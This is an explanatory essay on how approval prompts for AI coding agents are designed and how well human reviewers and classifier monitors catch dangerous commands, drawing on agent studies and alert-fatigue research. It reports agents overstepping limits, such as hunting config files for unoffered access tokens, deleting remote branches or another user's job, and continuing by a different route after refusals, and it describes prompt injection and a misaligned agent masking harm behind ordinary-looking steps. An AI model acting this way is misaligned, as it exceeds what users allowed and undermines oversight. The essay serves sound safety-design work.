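# Designing approval requests so that human overseers judge intent, not sanity

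## What is a person asked to judge in an approval request?

An approval request is a message that stops an AI agent until a person, the approver, allows or refuses its proposed action. A coding assistant may send one before it runs a command on a developer's computer, and a customer-service agent may send one before it cancels an order. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that an agent's possible actions are too many, and depend too much on circumstances, for a user to specify every permission before the work starts. Some decisions therefore have to wait until the agent proposes a specific action. Although the approver only answers yes or no, the decision is less simple than it looks.

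### Agents, tools and harnesses

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, divides the work between models that reason and tools that act. Anthropic's glossary for the same product describes the loop as gathering context, taking action, verifying the result and repeating until the task is done. A tool is something the model can do, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. In a tool call, which is one use of a tool, the model writes out the tool's name and its arguments ("cancel order", number 123), and other software carries out the call.

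That other software is the harness. The University of Washington's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* compares it to an operating system around the model. Tool calls pass through the harness, so a developer can have it stop them. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives an example from the company's toolkit for building agents, in which the developer marks the order-cancelling tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the harness records an interruption instead of running it, and returns the saved state of the run. Once the application receives a yes or a no, the run resumes from that state, even if much later.

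A harness uses standing rules, set in advance for classes of actions, to decide whether to allow a call, deny it or ask a person. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a developer denies every command of Amazon's cloud tool, a rule allowing one harmless listing command has no effect. The harness, not the model, enforces these rules, so the user's instructions can change what the model tries but not what the harness allows.

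If no rule covers an action, the session's permission mode determines how Claude Code handles it. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network access. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, whether or not anyone approved it. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe the sandbox with the question "What can it touch?" and approval with "When must it ask?"

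### One action, a plan, or finished work

The simplest approval request covers a single action. Claude Code's version shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and options that include yes, no, and yes without asking again for similar commands.

Plan approval covers a described sequence of steps. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads and explores, writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the source files until the user accepts it. The user can then let the edits run or approve them one at a time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) justifies this approach by arguing that several tool calls may carry out one decision the user has already approved, so a new call within that decision need not require a new approval. This reduces the number of approvals, but somebody or something must now judge whether each call stays within the approved decision.

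A person can also let the agent work and review the result afterwards. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that accepts file edits in the working directory without asking. This suits edits that version control can reverse, but not actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. In practice, people mix these approaches. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the survey respondents, 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents during the work, 52.3% checked the result at the end and 50.5% set limits beforehand.

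### Sanity checks and intent judgements

Every approval request raises two kinds of question. A sanity check tests whether an action is well formed, possible, permitted and within set limits, such as whether a file exists or a payment is below the ceiling. It requires no knowledge of what the user wants. An intent judgement decides whether the action matches what the user wanted in scope, target and timing. A refund to a real customer, for a valid amount and from an authorised account, can still go to the wrong customer. In pre-validation, software runs the sanity checks before any person sees the request.

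Engineers have long made a similar distinction between verification and validation. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, which take their formal definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" In NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, verification supplies evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in its specification. Validation compares the product with what its stakeholders expected, and NASA wants the intended users to carry it out whenever possible. A product enters validation only after it has passed verification, and some products then fail. To prevent this, NASA recommends writing a solid description early on of how people will use the system, and talking with them often.

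The comparison is useful, but it makes the agent's situation look better than it is. NASA's engineers verify a product against a document written for that product, which already states much of what the customer wants in a form that can be tested. An agent may have only one sentence to go on, so much less of what the user wants can be tested, and more depends on the person's judgement of intent.

It is also hard to say what intent is. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) defines expressed intent as the user's request as stated in trusted conversation, and authorised intent as the part of the inferred request that the system's policies permit. A program needs a definition of this sort, which avoids guessing at mental states. A user who approves her own agent's actions can also draw on her knowledge of what she meant. An approver who stands in for somebody else, such as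 an administrator, has to rely on the user's words.

An agent can have permission to do something the user did not intend. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed other projects too. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and altered the project's introductory document. Both are cases of overreach, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for, though neither agent necessarily broke a rule. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes the same gap in approvals, where a user who lets an agent use a GitHub tool to review one public issue may also give it access to every repository the tool can reach.

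### Where the distinction blurs

The split between sanity and intent is a working distinction, and some facts bear on both. For example, software can count the files or database rows an action would destroy without knowing anything about the user, but the count is also evidence about intent. Someone who asked an agent to tidy a folder probably did not want four thousand files deleted, and seeing that number would make an approver stop.

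The severity of an action's harm can be analyzed separately from whether the user asked for the action. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had a model grade flagged sessions from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, while deleting rows from a production database scored 7. With both scores, Anthropic could tell harm the user had requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

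A decision about a live action involves both intent and fact, because the damage the action could do determines how clear the evidence of the user's intent must be. Auto mode blocks force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, unless the user consents in the conversation. Anthropic requires the user to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch, so "You can force-push" is not enough. Editing a file in the working directory requires no such statement.

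Practitioners reason in much the same way. Among the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files and 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. Interviewees also cared about whether they could undo an action. An approver can use the answer to decide how much doubt about intent to accept, even though the question looks like a sanity check because backups and version control settle it.

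### An example: "clean up old branches"

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." In git, a version control system, a branch is a separate line of work. Developers have local branches on their own machines, and a server holds remote branches that the whole team can share. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

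Suppose the harness had put this command to the user. To answer properly, she would have to work through at least twelve questions.

| Question | Kind | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Is the command well formed? | Sanity | The command's syntax |
| Do the branches exist on the server? | Sanity | The server's list of branches |
| May this account delete them, or does a rule protect them? | Sanity | Access settings |
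| Does the number of deletions exceed a set limit? | Sanity | A count |
| Which branches does the pattern select? | Both | Software can list them; the user can spot one that does not belong |
| How old is each branch, and is that "old"? | Both | Git has the dates; the user chose the word |
| Does any branch hold work that is not in the main version? | Both | Software can compare them; the user knows whether the work matters |
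| Can anyone restore the branches later? | Both | Backups and server settings; the answer sets how sure the user must be |
| Who else works on them? | Both | Git names past authors; the user knows whether she meant to touch colleagues' work |
| Did she mean local branches, remote ones or both? | Intent | The user |
| Did "clean up" mean delete? | Intent | The user |
| Is this the right moment? | Intent | The user, who may know of a coming release |

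Anthropic says it blocked the deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only her local branches. It does not say the command was malformed or forbidden. If her account had permission to delete branches, the command could have passed all four sanity checks.

The table also shows that a request containing only the bare command leaves the person with work that software does better. Software can expand the pattern and look up dates and authors almost at once. A person would have to interrupt other work and run several commands to do the same, all for a dialog that users approve 97% of the time by Anthropic's count. But she knows immediately whether she meant to include the remote branches, which software cannot look up. Neither the user nor the harness can see some facts, such as whether a colleague's laptop holds the last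 copy of a deleted branch.

### Why an agent proposes something dangerous

The agent behind the branch deletion was trying to help. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and the two kinds of check do not work equally well against all of them.

An overeager agent understands the goal but takes a step that the user would not approve. In another incident from the log, an agent met an authentication error and began to search configuration files for other access tokens. Reading a file is usually permitted, and a token found that way may be valid, so sanity checks will let most of this through unless somebody has already written a rule against the particular act. Seeing that nobody offered the agent those credentials for this task takes an intent judgement.

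In an honest mistake, the agent gets a fact wrong, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's branch for its own. Sanity checks work best on these mistakes because the facts are often on record. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent picked the job on the computing cluster with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Looking up the owner would show whether the job belonged to someone else, but would not help if the user had two jobs with similar names. The branch deletion falls somewhere between a mistake and overeagerness, since Anthropic attributes it to both a misinterpreted instruction and an overeager model.

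In an injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and the agent reads and follows them. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that what an agent reads may supply the names, identifiers and facts a task needs, but may not add operations, targets or recipients that the user never authorised. Checking recipients against a fixed list of permitted destinations is a sanity check, and it stops crude attacks. Deciding whether a new recipient falls within the user's request is an intent judgement. Anthropic observes that its reviewing model can make that judgement without seeing the planted text, since sending a machine's environment variables (which may include passwords) to an outside address goes against the user's intent whatever prompted it. A human approver can make the same judgement, provided the request shows the address.

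The remaining reason is misalignment, which in its standard form means that a model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's post said the company had not seen this in practice, though it does look for it. Anthropic assessed its models' alignment in incidents from cybersecurity tests, where Claude was told it had no internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it. The company also signed an agreement with the outside evaluator METR for an independent investigation. A misaligned agent's requests are hard to judge because the agent may write the explanation for its own request and can choose steps that each look ordinary. If the harm is visible in the action, a deny rule or an attentive approver can still stop it without knowing the motive. But if every step looks harmless, neither a sanity check nor an intent judgement on a single action will find anything wrong. For that case, Anthropic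 points to monitoring the model's written reasoning, which may reveal a purpose that the actions do not.

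## How often do people catch a bad request?

Approval requests protect a user only if the reviewer refuses the bad ones. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of bad requests they refuse. This rate is hard to measure in ordinary use because nobody labels the requests as good or bad, and a mistaken approval may do no visible damage for weeks. An experimenter can instead plant bad requests and record the reviewer's answers.

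### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

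The testers refused the planted dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The decline over a session is less certain. Anthropic's article does not report how many sessions went past 50 prompts or how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the testers who reached 50 prompts had clicked fastest from the start, part of the decline comes from which testers were left rather than from a change in their behavior.

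Anthropic also compared the two reviewers command by command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in the table, for commands on which they agreed, can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
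| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone (89.0%). The testers had to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions to stop those six additional commands.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6%, or about 16. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too, which makes a person a weak backup for this sort of error. But these testers were answering a full stream of prompts. Someone who saw only the few commands that a classifier had doubts about might do better, though the table doesn't show whether they would.

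### What the experiment measured

The testers had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and a command that wiped the disk would not have harmed them. Some of them may reasonably have approved requests more freely for that reason. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. A developer protecting her own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%, but we can't tell from the experiment how much better.

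Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in the article that announced it as the new default. The vendor recorded the answers, but Anthropic published the results. The article does not list the planted commands or report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless requests during the study. That rate matters because a reviewer who refused every request would have a catch rate of 100%. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier had wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, but there is no such figure for the testers.

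Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about language models, accepted the main finding. He thought it clear that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that a classifier that catches 89% of these commands still lets 11% run. He called for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about injection attacks.

The planted commands limit the result more than any of this. No tester had asked for anything like them, and they were dangerous whatever the tester wanted. A tester could refuse one just by reading it and recognising the danger, which is close to a sanity check. A deny rule could have stopped some of them without a person or a model. So the experiment shows that people are unreliable at work that software can largely take over. It did not test how often a user would notice that her agent was about to delete the wrong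 branch, when the command looks ordinary and is a mistake only because it isn't what she wanted.

People do sometimes catch bad requests. For its March evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, some of them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action. The classifier let 17% of those actions through. The set can't show how often people catch such actions, because some cases were selected using employees' denials. Two other experiments come closer to testing how well people judge intent. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 7 of the 18 actions that each participant supervised were overreach. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 reviewers made 960 decisions.

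### When people know that threats are coming

Evidence from a browser game suggests that the testers' low catch rate was not due to a failure to recognise dangerous commands. In the game, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The developer's report, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of theirs.

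The game warned its players about threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Anthropic's testers had no warning and saw a single dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones. The players had also chosen to play a game about security, and some of them surely played more than once. The developer does not present the game as an academic study. Even so, a gap between 12% and 86% is hard to explain by lack of knowledge. Many people who can recognise a destructive command evidently approve one when they do not expect it.

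Some threats in the game were hard to catch even for forewarned players. Players missed 35.0% of the commands that reached outside the task, for example to read a file of cloud credentials. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. Players approved the command 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed the script's contents.

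Alertness also led players to block safe commands, such as one that clears out old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands. An approver who blocked that many safe commands would soon bring an agent's work to a halt, so a catch rate means little without the rate of wrong refusals.

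### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's March article reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of real permission prompts, and its *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) repeated the figure in May. By August the rate was 97%. Anthropic thought this suggested that many users were clicking by reflex, though it added that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

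The second half of that statement undercuts the first. An approval rate depends on three quantities: the share of requests that are bad (b), the catch rate (c), and the share of good requests that people refuse anyway (f), perhaps because they have changed their minds or would like a different approach. The refusal rate is then

b × c + (1 − b) × f

and a 97% approval rate shows only that this sum comes to 3%. Very different approvers can produce it. Take 1,000 requests, of which 20 are bad.

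| | Bad requests refused (of 20) | Good requests refused (of 980) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approver | 18 | 12 | 97% |
| Careless approver | 3 | 27 | 97% |

The careful approver catches 90% of bad requests and the careless one catches 15%, but nobody could tell them apart by counting approvals. The same formula shows how much the estimated catch rate depends on b, the share of requests that are bad. If people never refused a good request, a 3% refusal rate would mean they caught every bad request when b was 3%. Their catch rate would match the testers' 13.6% only if b were 22%, which is hard to believe of everyday coding.

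Bad requests are probably rare, though their true rate is uncertain. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public API and judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible. An approver who refused only those would approve 99.2% of requests. This comparison is rough because many of the calls came from other products, and because a harness lets the safest calls through without asking, so the requests that reach a person are riskier than the average call.

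*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a second model to rule on a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox. In a snapshot of internal use, this reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%. It also correctly refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test. The model does not get tired or bored, yet it approved a larger share of real requests than Claude Code's users did. A good reviewer should therefore have a high approval rate when most requests are harmless, so evidence that people aren't paying attention has to come from experiments with planted requests.

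Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for single permissions. Anthropic reads this as a sign that people look harder at some kinds of request. That is plausible, because a plan comes before work has started and states what the agent means to do in words the user can compare with what she wanted. But users may also reject more plans because they want one step changed, or because first plans are wrong far more often than single commands. So although the 39% shows that people are willing to refuse, we can't tell from it how many bad plans they accept.

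Approval rates also don't measure supervision that happens outside approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some people who have stopped answering prompts are evidently still watching the work and stepping in to provide information the agent lacks.

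### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also tried to compare the harm done under manual approval and in auto mode. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that the grading model scored at 7 or more out of 10 for harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower figure at every severity level Anthropic tested.

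These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they are hard to compare. For example, if there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, exactly 63 of each would involve serious unrequested harm if both modes had a harm rate of 0.63%. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic's article does not report how often each kind of session was flagged, so readers can't rule this out or correct for it.

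Users also chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, which would raise the manual figure. Auto mode sessions can run longer without a break and so have more chances to go wrong, which would raise the auto mode figure. Manual sessions can also include actions that no person reviewed, because many users have standing rules broad enough to let almost any command through. Auto mode sets the broadest of those rules aside, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from actions that nobody was asked about. Because the comparison covers two whole configurations as people really use them, it is decent evidence for choosing a default but weaker evidence about how well people review what they are shown.

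Anthropic's own advice reflects this. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August, after seeing the experiment's results, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic is assuming that people who know the stakes will review more carefully than the testers did. That is reasonable given the game, but the experiment did not measure it.

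### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno and colleagues asked approvers what they look at, which catch rates do not show. They built their survey from the recurring answers in the interviews, and respondents could choose several answers.

Just under half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some look at one part of the request, such as the file it names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). In the interviews, one practitioner who reads and approves each request called it exhausting. Another complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

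In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. Most said they would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights over the machine (56.1%).

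Approvers can sensibly save effort by relaxing when a request looks familiar and bounded. Software can do much of the checking, such as telling a read from a write, recognising a request for administrator rights and checking whether a path lies inside the project folder, but only the approver can say whether a request is unexpected. The weakness of this habit is that an approver will also relax at "npm run analyze", which looks familiar and bounded too.

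A third of respondents (33.6%) also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat a run of approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just have been tired or in a hurry.

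Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. They could not tell whether the new approach was consistent with their earlier refusals. An experiment that ends once the person approves or refuses would count each of those refusals as a catch.

These answers are self-reported by volunteers whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts and online communities. People who like discussing agent permissions may be more careful than most, or may want to appear so. The researchers didn't compare the answers with what respondents approved in practice, and 47.7% say they read carefully, which is hard to reconcile with testers missing six out of seven dangerous commands.

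Part of the explanation may be that people do not know when they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing in the work, so they had access to far more information than a permission prompt provides. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

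Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the defects and beginners fixed 16.7%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

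## Why does repeated asking wear out attention?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer of the planted commands as a session went on. Hospital researchers call a similar decline alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after receiving many, most of them unimportant. At least three mechanisms could explain the decline, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

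### Habituation, overload and learned irrelevance

Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated. It is involuntary and begins early. In *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, the security writer Schneier quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning.

Overload is a shortage of time or mental effort. Someone with ten requests to answer in a minute will give each one too little attention, even if they all look different and matter.

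In learned irrelevance, people stop acting on new warnings because most past ones were false, even when they have plenty of time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, treat useless alerts as one source of overload, because people have to sort them from the useful ones. But they suggest that people may also match their response rate to how often responding has been useful, which would happen even without overload.

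| Mechanism | Response falls with | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The number of similar-looking prompts a person has seen | Rest, a changed appearance, a distinct look for serious prompts |
| Overload | The number of requests in the time available | Fewer requests, and less work to answer each one |
| Learned irrelevance | The share of past warnings that were needless | Removing warnings that are nearly always needless |

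A developer who has just answered fifty harmless prompts has experienced all three, so the testers' decline can't show which one caused it. Studies of hospitals and web browsers separate them a little better.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks it against the patient's allergies and other medicines. If it finds a conflict, an alert interrupts the doctor, who can change the order or override the alert. Ancker and colleagues cite override rates of 49% to 96%. More recent studies also report high rates. In 2020, doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that rates can exceed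 90% and warns that false alerts can turn overriding into a habit.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations, overload and habituation (which they call desensitization), on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the clinicians received 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. The median clinician accepted almost none of the drug alerts and 19.4% of the reminders.

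Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning reminders the clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

These figures compare different clinicians, so they don't show that a given doctor is less likely to accept a reminder on a day with more of them. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit well with overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this. The evidence on repeats is easier to interpret. Clinicians overrode repeated reminders 87.9% of the time if they had overridden the first one, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted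 it.

To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Only the flu vaccine reminder showed an early peak and then a drop, and by late in the season many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. They concluded that they had no evidence of desensitization, but the test was weak. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so the new ones arrived in a familiar format. If they had habituated to the format, their response would have been low from the first day, with little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

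In a study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists at a children's hospital overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. The rate could have fallen this much without the pharmacists paying any more attention. Suppose they receive 1,000 alerts and accept 70. If the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they will accept 70 of the remaining 500, and the override rate will fall from 93% to 86%. The pharmacists would still be better off, with half the interruptions and the same number of useful alerts.

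Tiering ranks alerts by severity so that a hospital can interrupt clinicians only for the most serious ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists it with two other proposals: requiring a reason for overriding a severe alert, and using machine learning to suppress alerts based on how each prescriber responds. Single hospitals have shown that each is feasible, but feasibility doesn't establish that clinicians then catch more real dangers. Suppression software could also learn from a careless prescriber's responses to hide the alerts that prescriber most needs.

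### Were the overrides mistakes?

Like an approval rate, an override rate doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones. In the study by Alanazi and colleagues, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding an alert were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did, then in about 60% of overrides they followed the advice and still prescribed the drug. But a doctor in a hurry could also pick one of these reasons just to close the alert.

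Staff are right to dismiss some alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that was meant to make hospital staff check the home medicines of newly admitted patients but also appeared when an outpatient provider opened the record. Other alerts come at the wrong moment. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and getting an alert about resuscitation status, which was not a priority just then. Another participant reported no fatigue, because staff there had stopped relying on the alerts.

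Clinicians responded much better to alerts based on a patient's own genes. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of them, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 70% for patients with the slowest metabolism and 61% for those with intermediate metabolism. They accepted only 40% for patients with a record of taking such a painkiller, compared with 96% for all other patients, a figure calculated from the paper's counts.

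So these clinicians were not dismissing alerts by reflex. A doctor who knows a patient has taken a drug for years without trouble has a reason to override the alert, although past tolerance doesn't prove the drug is safe. The steady rate over five years is also evidence that recurring alerts don't always wear out attention. However, each clinician may have seen these alerts only rarely, which would have limited both habituation and overload.

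### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports what users did after about 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The click-through rate is the share of warnings after which the user continued to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
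| SSL (the browser can't confirm a secure connection to the right site) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Almost all the malware and phishing warnings were correct. An SSL warning can mean an attack, but a badly configured server can also trigger it. In both browsers, users ignored the less reliable SSL warnings far more often than the others, as learned irrelevance predicts.

Chrome users ignored SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users, a gap that reliability can't explain. Part of it arose because Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspect site but visits another nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, for the same behaviour. Chrome also barred users from clicking through on certain important sites, which could account for up to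 15 points of the 37-point gap. The Firefox figure is less certain than the others because it rests on about 11,000 warnings shown to users of pre-release versions.

Design explains much of the rest. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) report that in an earlier experiment, the design of the warnings accounted for a third to a half of the difference between the browsers. They then tested a new warning for Chrome. The old warning was heeded by 30.9% of the users who saw it, and a version with simpler wording in the same layout by 32.1%. When they also changed the layout, making the safe choice a bright blue button and putting the link to continue behind the word "Advanced", 58.3% heeded the warning. After Google released the new design, the rate among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

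The new text did little to help users understand the danger. When Felt and colleagues asked survey respondents which of two things might happen if they ignored the warning, 49.2% chose correctly, up from 37.7% but no better than guessing. The layout steered people away from the site whether or not they understood why. The lasting benefit is also weak evidence that the design resists habituation, because most users saw at most one SSL warning a month.

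### Prompts that look like other prompts

Layout and wording can also make people more likely to agree. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary reduced consent. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, which most people have learned to click through, the more likely users were to accept it blindly. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, found that people who saw a cookie dialog with a default button accepted cookies for more purposes, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often.

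People can therefore be habituated to a warning they have never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) with 600 people recruited online, who sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and animations. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a routine notice about their score. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, before any notices, and others saw it after dismissing 14 notices. When the warning was a location-permission request that closely resembled the notices, about 46% of the later group clicked through, compared with about 25% of the earlier group, which is 2.6 times the odds.

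Vance and colleagues found no significant change for two warnings that looked different, but so few people clicked through those warnings that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. To rule out general fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People who saw the duck late in the task reacted no faster than those who saw it at the start, so fatigue probably didn't cause the faster responses to look-alike warnings.

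### Prompts that change or demand attention

If sameness causes habituation, changing a prompt's appearance should slow it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from a store the researchers had built, and saw about five permission warnings per weekday. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had quizzed them on the list. Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 55% at the end. For students whose warnings looked different each time, the rate fell from 87% to 76%.

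Installing a forbidden app did no harm in either group, so learned irrelevance may explain part of the overall decline, but it can't explain the 21-point difference between the groups. A day without warnings also restored some of the response. The changing design slowed the decline, but the response to it still fell 11 points in three weeks.

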